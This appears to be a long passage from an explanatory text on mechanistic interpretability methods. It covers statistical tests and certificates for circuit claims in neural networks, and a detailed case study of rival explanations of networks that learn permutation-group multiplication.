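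| Neuron 1 | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Neuron 2 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Neuron 3 | 1, 0, 5 | 5 |
| Direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | 3, 2, 1 | 5 |

The direction in the last row combines neurons 1 and 2, neither of which has any effect alone. The two runs differ by 4 on neuron 1, and the swap adds half of this difference to each of the two neurons. Neuron 2 rises to 2, and its weight of 2 offsets the halving. The swap therefore works perfectly, but by activating a route that the network never uses. Ablation doesn't expose this problem, because removing the direction from the run on x = 1 leaves activations of 0.5, −0.5 and 1, so the output falls to 0 and the direction appears essential.

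Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in language models, on the John and Mary task and in factual recall. They also presented a direction that held up, at a location where earlier circuit analysis had given reasons to expect it, and they did not conclude that such swaps are useless.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) showed that Makelov and colleagues' definition of an illusion also covers some intuitive and desirable explanations that both sides accept. They attributed the illusions found in real models to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated the directions.

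The small network shows why a good criterion is hard to find. Requiring swaps to produce only activations that occur on real inputs would rule out the misleading direction, because the activations 3, 2, 1 never occur together. But it would also rule out neuron 3, the correct answer, because neurons 1 and 3 are always equal in normal runs, so 1, 0, 5 never occurs either. A more selective test is to repeat each swap while holding neuron 2 at its usual value of 0. The output then stays at 1 for the misleading direction but still changes to 5 for neuron 3. In a large model, researchers would first have to identify which directions are normally inactive, and the answer could depend on the inputs they check.

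Some of the disagreement is about what the swap is supposed to show. A successful swap is enough to show that someone can control the output through a direction. To show that the network itself uses the direction, the researcher also has to show that the effect travels along a route that is active in normal runs.

### Giving a false explanation a chance to fail

A comparison of fit should give both explanations the same freedom. For networks, this means using the same class of alignment map, the same number of dimensions for each variable and the same amount of searching. If one explanation has three variables and the other has two, the first still gets more dimensions in total, so the comparison is worth repeating with equal total dimensions.

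Baselines can then measure how much of a score comes from the map. One baseline fits the same kind of map to an untrained network with the same architecture. Another keeps the trained network but shuffles the values of the algorithm's variables among the inputs, so that they no longer match, and fits the map again. Suppose a complex map scores 98 percent on the trained network and 96 percent on an untrained one, while a linear map scores 88 and 54 percent. The linear map's 88 percent is much better evidence, because an untrained network would rarely produce that score.

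Small gaps also need to be checked against chance. In *HydroMind*, Fang, Sun and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent carry out hydrological studies and rechecked its 84 claims about how one model or method compared with another. Thirteen failed, all because the stated difference could have been random variation. The failure rate was 30 percent when the agent had general tools, 20 percent when it also had modelling tools, and 5 percent when it also had to follow a research procedure. Only the agent following the procedure wrote down in advance how large a difference would count. The result fits Beven's advice to set limits before running any model, but the procedure also changed other things, and the agent studied each question only once per condition.

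Researchers should score an explanation on different interventions from those they used to fit the map. On the John and Mary task, they could fit the map with one set of names and test it with another, or fit it on swaps of a single variable and test it on swaps of two variables at once. The two-variable test is stricter, because the explanation has to predict how its parts work together.

New kinds of input can distinguish between explanations that make the same predictions on familiar ones. *Analyzing the generalization capabilities of a hybrid hydrological model for extrapolation* (Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues, 2025) compared hybrids with plain LSTMs on extreme events. The two did about equally well in most cases, but the hybrids had slightly lower errors in the most extreme ones and could produce higher flood peaks. This suggests that built-in equations help a little where data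 are scarce. The advantage would support these particular equations only if it disappeared when the absurd model replaced the standard one.

Finally, a correct prediction about an internal quantity supports an explanation most when the rival explanation predicts something different. Soil moisture was a poor choice because even the absurd model predicted it almost correctly. The modular addition test that left only one circle of number representations was better, because only the pizza account predicted errors when the two numbers differed by certain amounts.

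## How many measurements a verdict needs

Even a well-designed comparison covers only some of the possible prompts, so luck affects every score. If a circuit matches the full model's answer on 90 of 100 random prompts, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 82 to 95 percent. A rival circuit that matched on 86 might be more faithful.

### Prompts, interventions and seeds are all samples

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat the search for a circuit as an estimation problem. A connection's effect on the output has an exact value for one prompt and one altered version of it, but that value varies across prompts. Researchers estimate the average effect over all prompts of the same kind from a limited dataset and keep the connections whose estimates pass a threshold. The threshold magnifies small errors, because a connection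 just above it may drop out of the circuit when the prompts change, even if its estimated effect hardly moves.

Méloux and colleagues made 100 new versions of each dataset by drawing prompts at random from the original, and repeated the whole search for circuits on each version. They also varied the wording of the prompts and the search settings. Across three tasks and three language models, the circuits they found were highly unstable under nearly all of these changes.

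The interventions are a sample too. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, points out that a score is an average over a chosen population of interventions. A researcher who swaps each variable with probability 0.1 tests mild changes, and one who uses a probability of 0.5 tests much more severe ones, so their scores support different claims. For any score between 0 and 1, the following number of interventions guarantees a margin of error ε with probability 1 − δ:

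n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

At 95 percent confidence, a margin of 5 percentage points takes about 740 interventions, and a margin of 2 points takes about 4,600.

The formula holds only if the researcher fixes n in advance. Someone who checks the score after every hundred interventions, and stops when it looks good, has many chances to get a good score by luck. Asiaee recommends intervals that stay valid however often the researcher looks. After 1,000 interventions, the simplest kind has a margin of 9.5 points, compared with 4.3 for the ordinary interval. A kind that adapts to the observed variance needed 10 to 30 times fewer interventions in Asiaee's experiments.

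More prompts and interventions reduce the uncertainty about one network, but not about networks trained from other seeds. Even if only 55 percent of seeds led to a particular mechanism, five training runs with different seeds would all end in it about one time in twenty.

Choosing the best of many circuits inflates its score, just as trying many alignment maps does. A circuit with a true success rate of 88 percent has a 23 percent chance of scoring above 90 percent on 100 prompts. If ten such circuits are each tested on a separate set of 100 prompts, the chance that at least one scores above 90 percent is 92 percent. *MIB* guards against this by providing separate data for finding circuits, tuning methods and testing, plus a private test set.

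### Three tests of published circuits

Researchers also need a standard for judging a score. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems for statisticians, notes that researchers have no agreed way to assess whether an interpretation is complete or minimal. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) proposed tests for such properties in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. Each test computes a p-value, the probability of getting results at least as extreme as those observed if a *null hypothesis* were true. If the p-value is below 0.05, the researcher rejects the null hypothesis.

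The *equivalence* test checks whether the circuit does the task as well as the full model. The null hypothesis is that the circuit scores higher than the model on between 40 and 60 percent of inputs, and the test statistic is how far the observed share is from 50 percent.

The *independence* test checks whether the rest of the network retains anything relevant to the task once the circuit is removed. Under the null hypothesis, the scores of the remaining network are unrelated to those of the full model. The test statistic, the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion, can detect nonlinear relationships. Shi and colleagues compared its value with those they got after randomly shuffling the scores.

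Shi and colleagues used the *minimality* test to look for unnecessary connections in a circuit. They added a random path to the circuit, removed one of the new connections and recorded how much the score changed, repeating this at least 1,000 times per circuit. For each of the circuit's own connections, the null hypothesis is that removing it has a larger effect on the score than 90 percent of the random removals. Rejecting this hypothesis means the connection is unnecessary. Since a circuit has many connections, they divided the 0.05 significance threshold by the number tested.

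Shi and colleagues applied the tests to four circuits that researchers had previously found in trained transformers. Two were in GPT-2 small, one for the John and Mary task and one for naming a year later than the one in the prompt. The other two were in smaller transformers, one for induction and one for completing variable names in the documentation of Python code. As a check, they also tested two transformers compiled from known programs with a tool called Tracr, so the correct circuits were certain.

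| Circuit | Inputs on which it beats the full model | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | None (scores are identical) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | 3% | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| John and Mary | 24% | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Later year | 7% | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Python documentation | 10% | Fail | Fail | Unclear |

The last entry is unclear because the main results list the Python circuit as minimal, but in the appendix fewer than half of its connections differ significantly from the random ones. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the connections in the circuit for later years, and about a fifth of those in the John and Mary circuit, without making either less faithful.

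The compiled circuits show that the tests can pass a correct circuit, but not that they reliably reject an incorrect one. In the equivalence and independence tests, the null hypothesis favours the circuit, so a circuit can pass because there are too few data to reject it. For example, a circuit that outperforms the model on 2 of 10 inputs passes the equivalence test with a p-value of 0.18, but one that does so on 20 of 100 clearly fails. Shi and colleagues did not study how often their tests pass an incorrect circuit. The equivalence test also counts only how often the circuit outperforms the model, not by how much. It would pass a circuit that is far better than the model on half of the inputs and far worse on the rest, even though the two would hardly share a mechanism.

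They therefore added easier tests, which a circuit passes if it beats at least 96 of 100 random circuits. The published circuits fall short of the ideal, but the two GPT-2 circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90 percent of the model's connections.

### The least that a claim can cost

When a claim fails a test like these, the claim may be false, or there may be too little data. *Same behavior, different mechanism* gives a theory of how much evidence a claim about mechanism needs. A *certificate* is a rule for deciding when to assert the claim. If the claim is false, the probability of asserting it must be at most α, for every possible network and however long the experiment runs.

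Whether a certificate is possible depends on the networks for which the claim would be false. If one of them would respond to every allowed experiment exactly as the real network does, no amount of data can establish the claim. Otherwise, the difficulty depends on the false alternative that is hardest to tell apart from the real network. The *information distance* D* measures how much an average trial reveals about the difference between the two:

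D*(θ) = max over w of min over θ′ of Σ w_a KL(P_a ‖ P′_a)

Here θ is the real network and θ′ is any network that would make the claim false. The sum runs over the allowed experiments a, and w_a is the share of trials spent on each. P_a and P′_a are the probabilities of the possible results under θ and θ′. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average amount by which one result raises the log odds of θ over θ′. The minimum selects the alternative that is hardest to distinguish from θ, and the maximum selects the best division of trials.

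A certificate that is sure to assert the claim eventually needs, on average, at least

ln(1/α) / D*

trials. At α = 0.05, the evidence has to reach odds of 20 to 1, and ln 20 is about 3.0. If each trial adds 0.01 on average, this takes about 300 interventions.

Suppose the claim is that swapping a certain set of heads changes the answer as predicted more than 90 percent of the time. The cost then depends on the true rate:

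| True success rate | D* | Minimum average number of interventions |
|---|---|---|
| 94% | 0.010 | 290 |
| 91% | 0.00057 | 5,200 |
| 90.1% | 0.0000056 | 540,000 |

When the true rate is close to the threshold, a gap ten times smaller makes the claim about a hundred times as expensive.

The study also describes two networks for which D* is exactly zero. In one, four noisy units form a loop, and each computes whether an odd number of the other three are on, with a reliability of 78 to 85 percent. In the other, a signal passes along a chain, and each link copies it correctly about 70 percent of the time. The experimenter sets one unit as the input and reads the output two steps later. In both networks, the output equals the input 57.8 percent of the time, whatever states the other units start in. No number of trials limited to this input and output can therefore show whether the units feed back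 on one another. Recording a single unit inside the network brings the odds to 20 to 1 in about 17 trials, and recording all four takes about four trials.

### Why "some circuit suffices" is cheaper than "no smaller one does"

The same researchers applied the theory to attention heads in GPT-2 small and five models of the same design that differed from one another only in seed. All six were at least 98.9 percent accurate on the John and Mary task. For each set of heads, the researchers replaced the heads' outputs at the last token with those from a prompt that repeats the other name. The swap succeeds if the model then gives the other prompt's answer a higher probability than the original answer.

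At a threshold of 90 percent, GPT-2 small needed three heads and each of the other models needed two. This is a real difference, since the best pair in GPT-2 small succeeded only 47 percent of the time. But some differences in circuit size depend on tiny changes in success rate. At a threshold of 95 percent, one of the models needed two heads, then three, then two again over the second half of its training, because its best pair's success rate moved between 93.7 and 96.3 percent, even though the model's accuracy on the task hardly changed.

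Researchers often test candidate circuits on a batch of prompts and accept the claim if any candidate passes. To measure how often this method accepts a false claim, the study set the threshold half a percentage point above the best candidate's true rate, so the claim was false. The method accepted it 38 percent of the time with 100 prompts and 16 percent of the time with 2,000. Certificates accepted no false claims in 3,600 trials.

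To certify that some set of at most three heads suffices, a researcher needs only one set that works. To certify that no smaller set suffices, the researcher has to rule out every smaller set, so the costs add up. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model with 336 heads, illustrates this on a task of naming capital cities:

| Claim at a 90 percent threshold | Interventions used |
|---|---|
| Some set of at most three heads suffices | 100 |
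| No single head suffices | 800 |
| No pair of heads suffices | 114,148 |

There are 56,280 pairs, so the last claim took only about two interventions per pair. That was enough for most pairs, because one with a true success rate of 90 percent would fail both interventions only 1 percent of the time.

Even a claim that some circuit suffices can take many interventions to certify if the circuit barely passes. GPT-2 small's best set of three heads succeeds 90.5 percent of the time, and certifying it typically took about 94,000 interventions. In one of the other models, the best pair succeeds 97.5 percent of the time, and certifying it typically took 391 interventions.

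### Registering a claim before testing it

Since a short pilot gives a rough value for D*, researchers can predict what a claim will cost before they test it. The study did this with seven language models of 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters and three tasks. For most models, the procedure was:

1. Search for promising sets of heads on 256 pairs of prompts.
2. Estimate the success rates of the best sets on 4,000 further pairs.
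3. Write down each claim, up to six candidate sets, and the predicted number of interventions.
4. Intervene on newly drawn pairs until the evidence is strong enough or the budget runs out.
5. Check the certified set on another 10,000 or 20,000 pairs.

The search could cover a huge number of sets without the certificate needing many more interventions, because only prompts drawn after the search had proposed a set counted as evidence about it. The top candidate had to reach odds of 40 to 1 instead of 20 to 1, and the second had to reach 120 to 1. Treating all possible sets equally would typically have taken 3.4 times as many interventions.

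The researchers registered 224 claims and tested 223, because one would have exceeded its measurement budget. They certified 220, and every certified set also passed the final check. The three failures were in the smallest model at a threshold of 98 percent, where the best sets succeeded between 98.0 and 98.1 percent of the time. The number of measurements fell within the predicted range in 89 percent of the certified cases, compared with the 80 percent expected.

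The researchers registered a claim only if a set had already passed the threshold in the pilot, so this high success rate does not mean that most claims about circuits are true. It shows that the procedure can confirm promising claims with a predictable number of measurements.

Registering a prediction is a harder test when the prediction could easily fail. In *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* (2026), Bugaud proposes a procedure called Predict-Intervene-Validate. The researcher first derives a prediction from the proposed mechanism and registers it before generating the test data. The researcher then intervenes on the mechanism at several strengths, with controls, and finally tests whether the claim still holds under new conditions without readjusting any settings.

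Bugaud used this approach to test the claim that some dimensions of small recurrent networks' internal state do not vary with the input. On 300 newly trained networks, 97.8 percent of the positive predictions were right, and 92.0 percent of the positive cases were predicted correctly. Interventions on the proposed mechanism had the expected effect in all 393 cases. The test was able to reject hypotheses, since 13 of the 15 candidates failed their registered thresholds. Because the study sampled trained networks as well as inputs, it allows a conclusion about a population of networks and not only about one.

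### Trying the method where the answer is known

A precise measurement can still be wrong if the method is biased, and more data won't reveal the bias. Researchers can check a method for bias by trying it on networks whose mechanism they know. *InterpBench* (2024) provides 86 small transformers trained to contain known circuits. On these, the search method ACDC identified the true circuits much better than Subnetwork Probing, another search method, but did not differ significantly from a faster gradient-based method. *MIB* includes one such model for the John and Mary task and also scores random circuits as a baseline.

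A researcher could test a comparison between rival explanations the same way, by training some networks to run one algorithm and some to run the other, then counting how often the comparison identifies the right one. Even 86 correct verdicts out of 86 would be compatible with an error rate of about 3 percent on similar networks. The InterpBench models are very small and each contains only one algorithm, so the error rate on large language models could be much higher, and success on InterpBench is weaker evidence for a method than failure is against it.

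### What a certificate leaves open

The certificates for circuits establish that certain heads are enough to change the answer in the intended way, but not what those heads compute. In GPT-2 small, the certified set consists of three heads that earlier researchers had found to steer the name movers away from the repeated name. The set is not the whole mechanism either, because it leaves out the name movers, which copy the answer to the output. For refusal, 120 to 200 interventions in each of five models were enough to certify that removing some direction stops the model from refusing more than 90 percent of harmful requests, but the certificates don't establish what the direction represents.

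Suppose the three heads in GPT-2 small matter under two rival accounts. Under one, they pass on which name is repeated, and under the other, whether that name comes first or second in the sentence. The swaps in the study changed both properties at once, so the accounts predict the same results, and the information distance between them is zero.

A different swap could separate the two accounts. The base prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the heads' outputs come from "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", which repeats the same name but changes its position. The model should still answer "Mary" if the heads pass on the name, but "John" if they pass on the position, because it would then avoid the first name. Suppose the true account predicts the answer correctly 90 percent of the time and its rival 10 percent. Each swap then adds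 about 1.8 to the logarithm of the odds on average, so the minimum average number of interventions needed to reach 20 to 1 is less than two. The heads might also pass on both kinds of information, and ruling that out would mean testing a separate claim with its own interventions.

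## A dispute followed from start to finish: networks that multiply permutations

Between 2023 and 2024, three groups of researchers trained the same kind of small network on the same task and published three different explanations of how it worked. The first two groups disagreed even though the network is small enough to test on every possible input.

### The task and the network

A permutation rearranges a set of objects. The notation 213 means that object 1 moves to place 2, object 2 moves to place 1 and object 3 stays in place 3. The product of two permutations applies the right one first and then the left one. Let x = 213 and y = 132. Here y moves object 3 to place 2, and x then moves whatever is in place 2 to place 1, so xy moves object 3 to place 1. Working out the other two objects in the same way gives xy = 231. The order matters, because yx = 312.

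Three objects have six permutations, which mathematicians call the group S3. Five objects have 120, the group S5, and therefore 14,400 pairs to multiply. The network receives the two permutations only as labels, with no information about what they do, and gives each candidate answer z a score:

score(z) = bias(z) + Σᵢ uᵢ(z) × ReLU(lᵢ(x) + rᵢ(y))

Each neuron i in the single hidden layer adds a number for the left input to a number for the right input. ReLU replaces a negative sum with zero, and the output weight uᵢ(z) determines how the result changes the score of z. During training, these networks first memorise the training pairs and only much later answer correctly on the other pairs.

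### The representation account

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network multiplies matrices. A *representation* ρ assigns a matrix to each permutation so that ρ(x)ρ(y) = ρ(xy). For S3, if the three objects sit at the corners of an equilateral triangle, every permutation is a rotation or reflection of the triangle, which a 2 × 2 matrix can describe. A representation is *irreducible* if it cannot be split into smaller ones. S5 has seven irreducible representations, and two matter most here. The sign representation is 1 for permutations made of an even number of swaps and −1 for the rest. The standard representation extends the triangle example to five objects, using 4 × 4 matrices.

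In this account the network works in three steps:

1. It converts the inputs into the matrices ρ(x) and ρ(y).
2. It multiplies them to get ρ(xy).
3. It scores each candidate z by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(xy)ρ(z⁻¹), where z⁻¹ undoes z.

The trace is largest when z = xy, because the matrix is then the identity. For the triangle, the trace is 2 for the identity, 0 for a reflection and −1 for a rotation.

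The evidence came mainly from one network trained on S5. Traces from the sign and standard representations explained 84.8 percent of the variance in its scores. Of its 128 neurons, 7 encoded only the sign representation, 119 encoded only the standard one, and 2 were always off. Chughtai and colleagues could recover the standard matrix of the product almost exactly from the neurons' activations. When they removed the part of the activations that carried this matrix, the loss rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, well above the 4.79 expected from random guessing. Removing the parts that depended on only one input made no difference.

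### The coset account

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) repeated the setup but argued instead that each neuron tests whether the product belongs to a certain *coset*. A *subgroup* is a set of permutations whose products and inverses stay in the set, such as all those that leave object 1 in place 1. Multiplying every member of a subgroup by one fixed permutation gives a coset, such as all the permutations that move object 3 to place 1.

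A neuron for S3 can test whether xy moves object 3 to place 1. Suppose places 1, 2 and 3 have the values 2, 0 and −2. Then l(x) is the value of the place whose contents x moves to place 1, and r(y) is minus the value of the place to which y moves object 3. The sum l(x) + r(y) is zero exactly when these two places are the same, which means that xy moves object 3 to place 1. With x = 213 and y = 132, both are place 2, so the sum is 0 and the neuron stays off. With the inputs exchanged, the product is 312, which does not move object 3 to place 1, and the neuron fires because the sum is 2 + 2 = 4.

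When the neuron fires, its output weights lower the score of every candidate that moves object 3 to place 1. A network with one such neuron for each object and place needs nine neurons for S3 and 25 for S5. No neuron ever lowers the score of the right answer. These are the scores that the two accounts give for x = 213 and y = 132:

| Candidate | Trace (representation account) | Score from nine neurons (coset account) |
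|---|---|---|
| 231 (right) | 2 | 0 |
| 213 | 0 | −2 |
| 132 | 0 | −2 |
| 321 | 0 | −4 |
| 123 | −1 | −4 |
| 312 | −1 | −4 |

### Evidence that fits both accounts

The two columns have a correlation of 0.89, although the nine neurons never multiply matrices. Stander and colleagues proved a more general link between shared cosets and traces, so the match between the network's scores and the traces gives little reason to prefer the representation account. The two accounts disagree about some wrong answers. The first column gives the same score to 213, 132 and 321, while the second does not. This difference would show up in the 15 percent of variance that the traces left unexplained, which Chughtai and colleagues treated as noise.

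Recovering the matrix doesn't settle the dispute either, because it can also be recovered from a network of coset neurons. The example neuron's output, averaged over all pairs of inputs with the same product, is zero if the product moves object 3 to place 1 and a fixed positive number otherwise. The averages for all the neurons therefore show where each object ends up, which is the same information as a matrix for the product.

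The activations of single neurons also fit the coset account. Stander and colleagues illustrate an S5 neuron with the evenly spaced values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. For such a neuron, 39 percent of the variance in activation depends on the left input alone, 39 percent on the right input alone, 12 percent on the product, and 11 percent on none of these. Chughtai and colleagues had measured 40, 37, 11 and 12 percent in their standard neurons, and guessed that the final 12 percent was a by-product of multiplying matrices with ReLU. The agreement is only a rough check, because other spacings give other percentages, but it removes a reason to think that the neurons multiply matrices.

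Both groups ran ablations, but these could not distinguish the two accounts because nearly all the neurons fit both. Across 128 networks trained on S5 and 100 trained on S6, Stander and colleagues found that over 99.2 percent of neurons varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than overall. Removing the others left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S5 networks, but this is a weak test because it removes only about one neuron per network. In a stronger test, they also removed neurons that fitted the cosets less exactly, 24 of 128 in the median network, and median accuracy was still 100 percent.

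Some of Stander and colleagues' other evidence does count against the representation account as first stated. Most neurons were almost exactly constant on each coset, which matrix multiplication gives no reason to expect. Such precise agreement could hardly have arisen by chance, even though they chose the best-fitting of S5's 156 subgroups for each neuron. Neurons for the same coset also had similar output weights, with an average correlation of 0.81. The correlation was about zero for neurons whose subgroups were of the same type but not identical, even though these neurons often used the same representation.

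### Interventions that a false explanation would pass

Stander and colleagues then changed the networks in ways that should have predictable effects if the coset account is right. For example, reversing the sign of only one of a neuron's two inputs should stop the neuron from working, because the values no longer cancel. All the results matched the predictions.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, repeated these interventions on networks that add numbers modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, this group has no subgroups except the whole group and the one that contains only zero, so the coset account cannot be true of these networks. They responded in the same way:

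| Change to the network | Accuracy on S5 (%) | Accuracy on addition modulo 53 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99 | 99.55 |
| Exchange left and right input weights | 1 | 3.85 |
| Reverse the sign of one input | 0 | 0 |
| Reverse the signs of both inputs | 100 | 99.69 |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100 | 99.88 |
| Add noise with mean 1 | 88 | 49.80 |
| Add noise with mean −1 | 98 | 83.17 |

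Stander and colleagues had stressed that replacing ReLU with the absolute value sharply lowered the loss, which the representation account did not predict. Wu and colleagues give a simpler explanation. ReLU(s) equals (s + |s|)/2, and the s/2 terms cancel when the network adds up its neurons. Using |s| therefore roughly doubles the scores, which lowers the loss of any network that already gives the right answers.

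The interventions give the coset account little support, because a network with a different mechanism also passes them. They were still worth running, since they could have refuted the account.

### A third account

Wu and colleagues found that both groups had described single neurons correctly but had not explained how the neurons work together. Their own account uses *ρ-sets*. A ρ-set is a finite set of vectors that the matrices of a representation only exchange with one another, as rotations and reflections exchange the corners of a triangle. In S5, the standard representation exchanges five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. A group of neurons that uses one ρ-set contributes

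score(z) = −Σ bᵀρ(z)b′ × ReLU(bᵀρ(x)a − aᵀρ(y)b′)

The sum covers every pair of vectors b and b′ in the set, and a is a fixed vector that all the neurons in the group share. The nine neurons for S3 have this form, with the corners of the triangle as the vectors b and b′. The values 2, 0 and −2 measure how far a points towards each corner.

A neuron's values on one of its inputs have the ρ-set form exactly when they come from a single irreducible representation and are constant on cosets. Neither property implies the other. The trace of the standard representation comes from one representation but is not constant on the cosets of any useful subgroup. A function that is constant on cosets can mix several representations, so the coset account cannot explain why each neuron uses only one.

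The account's new part is how the neurons relate to one another, especially through the shared vector a. For the wrong candidate 213 in the example, the three relevant neurons have sums of 0, 2 and −2 before ReLU. With shared values, the sums for any candidate add up to zero, so a wrong candidate always has at least one positive sum, which lowers its score. If each neuron had its own values, all the nonzero sums could be negative. ReLU would then set them to zero, and the wrong candidate would tie with the right one.

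Because a is shared, every pair of inputs produces the same six scores as in the table, only attached to different candidates. The right answer therefore always scores 2 more than the next-best candidate, so checking one pair of inputs is enough to check all 36.

The ρ-set account also offers a solution to a puzzle in the 2023 paper, where networks learned the standard representation much more often than another four-dimensional one, formed by multiplying each standard matrix by the sign of its permutation. The smallest ρ-set has 5 vectors for the standard representation and 10 for the other, so a complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons for the first and 100 for the second. Wu and colleagues report that the size of the smallest ρ-set predicts the full ranking of representations by how often networks learn them. Chughtai and colleagues described three representations in the middle of that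 ranking as about equally common, so the evidence is clearest at the two ends.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

To compare the explanations, Wu and colleagues used a test that Gross and others had developed on a network that finds the largest of four numbers. The idea is that someone who understands a network should be able to prove that it is accurate without trying every input. For each explanation, they wrote a program that computes a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy:

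1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Find the margin by which the right answer beats every other answer in the idealised network.
3. Use the differences in weights to bound how far the real network's scores can depart from the idealised ones.
4. Count the pairs of inputs for which the margin is larger than this bound.

Suppose the idealised network's margin is 10. If the real network's scores can shift that margin by at most 6 on some pair of inputs, the real network must get that pair right. If the limit is 12, the program cannot count the pair as correct, even though the network may well get it right.

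The guarantee is valid whatever explanation the program receives. A false explanation can lower the proven accuracy but cannot raise it above the true accuracy. Wu and colleagues could therefore safely try several ways of assigning neurons to ρ-sets and keep the one with the best result. With interchange accuracy, this kind of search can make a false explanation look good.

Running time matters as well, because a program could find the exact accuracy without any explanation by testing all 14,400 pairs. For m neurons and a group of size n, this brute-force method takes on the order of mn³ steps, or about 220 million for S5 with 128 neurons. The ρ-set program takes on the order of mn², or about 1.8 million, because the idealised network needs only one check and the bound in step 3 is quick to compute. The measured advantage was much smaller. The ρ-set program took 0.75 seconds, not including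 the time to find the ρ-sets, and brute force took 2.20 seconds.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S5:

| Program | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 100% | 2.20 |
| Coset account | 0% | Not reported |
| ρ-set account | 50.4% | 0.75 |

The accuracy guaranteed by the ρ-set program averaged 50.4 percent, but it was at least 95 percent for 45 of the networks and close to zero for about as many others. The representation account did not lead to a useful guarantee, because it does not specify how the neurons multiply the matrices and so does not determine an idealised network.

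### What a failed proof means

A guarantee of 0 percent is weak evidence that the coset account is false. The program uses the worst case for everything an explanation leaves unspecified, and the coset account leaves a lot unspecified, including the exact values on each coset and most of the output weights. Wu and colleagues say that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been stronger than necessary. They also tried to prove limits on the networks' loss instead of their accuracy, and got no meaningful result even with the ρ-set account. That account had given nearly perfect accuracy guarantees for many of the same networks, so a proof can fail because the method is too crude.

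The failure does show that the coset account is incomplete. Stander and colleagues wrote that they had completely reverse-engineered the networks, and a complete description should have allowed a better guarantee than zero. The representation account has a more serious problem. Its central claim is that the network multiplies matrices, but the ρ-set account explains the evidence for this without a separate multiplication step. Only its finding that each neuron uses a single irreducible representation still stands.

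The comparison between the programs was not fully controlled. The coset account leaves out the bias term, which is large in these networks, so Wu and colleagues trained separate networks without it for the coset program. The ρ-set account also adds several claims at once, about the shared vector, the pairs of vectors and the output weights. Adding these to the program one at a time would show which of them the guarantee depends on.

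A high guarantee is much stronger evidence than a failed one. It requires the real network's weights to be close to the idealised network's, which leaves little room for a different mechanism. For the 45 networks with guarantees of at least 95 percent, I think the ρ-set account is about as well established as any explanation of a trained network.

### The other 55 networks

Some of the remaining 55 networks also fitted the ρ-set account. Wu and colleagues inspected the networks and found that 55 of all 100 fitted it, with an average guarantee of 91.7 percent. So about ten networks fitted the account but differed too much from the idealised network for a guarantee of 95 percent.

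The other 45 networks departed from the account in one or both of two ways. In some, neurons that should have shared the same vector a did not. These networks had higher losses and larger weights, which suggests that training had stopped at a worse solution. In some networks, certain pairs of vectors had no neuron. Wu and colleagues suspect that these networks approximate the full sum with a sample of its terms, as one can estimate an integral from a limited number of points.

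All 100 networks multiply permutations almost perfectly, and in all of them the neurons use single representations and are constant on cosets. Someone who checked only these properties would have concluded that one explanation covers every network. The failed proofs led Wu and colleagues to look again and find 45 exceptions. Nobody has yet explained how these 45 networks get the right answers, so the dispute is only partly resolved.

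### Whether the method can scale

The ρ-set program's speed advantage should grow with the size of the group, but the account fits networks trained on other groups less well. Wu and colleagues found that it did not fit 48 percent of networks trained on S4 and 78 percent of those trained on A5, the group of 60 even permutations in S5. Missing pairs were the more common problem when the ρ-sets were large compared with the group.

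Accuracy is harder to prove for language models. A proof needs an exact definition of the right answer for every input, which exists for multiplication but not for most uses of language. Each layer of a deep network can also magnify the errors of the one before, so worst-case bounds quickly become too loose to be useful. Circuits in language models usually leave part of a behaviour unexplained, and that part could easily exceed the margin. Such proofs therefore seem best suited to small networks, or to small parts of large ones with a precisely defined task.

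### Later work

Researchers describe the outcome of the dispute differently. McCracken and colleagues wrote that the coset findings refuted the claim that networks use the representation algorithm for every group. In their own account of modular addition, they call the sets of nearby answers "approximate cosets", and they conjecture that the idea extends to other groups. *Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) cites all three papers together as evidence that networks learn Fourier features, which for a general group means its irreducible representations.

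Theory now explains part of what the three groups observed. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied networks that square each neuron's input instead of applying ReLU. For any finite group, they proved that under a close approximation of early training, each neuron almost surely settles on one irreducible representation, together with its complex conjugate where that is different. They also proved that the input and output weights line up as Wu and colleagues had observed.

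For groups in which order doesn't matter, such as modular addition with an odd modulus, He and colleagues proved that the neurons spread evenly around a circle instead of gathering at a few points, so the theorem does not produce ρ-sets. The mix of learned representations also differed. On S4, the networks learned the higher-dimensional ones more often, which He and colleagues attribute to the random starting weights rather than to the number of neurons a circuit needs. The ρ-set account may therefore depend on ReLU or on the penalty for large weights that Wu and colleagues used in training. Training otherwise identical networks with each activation function, with and without the penalty, would show which one matters.
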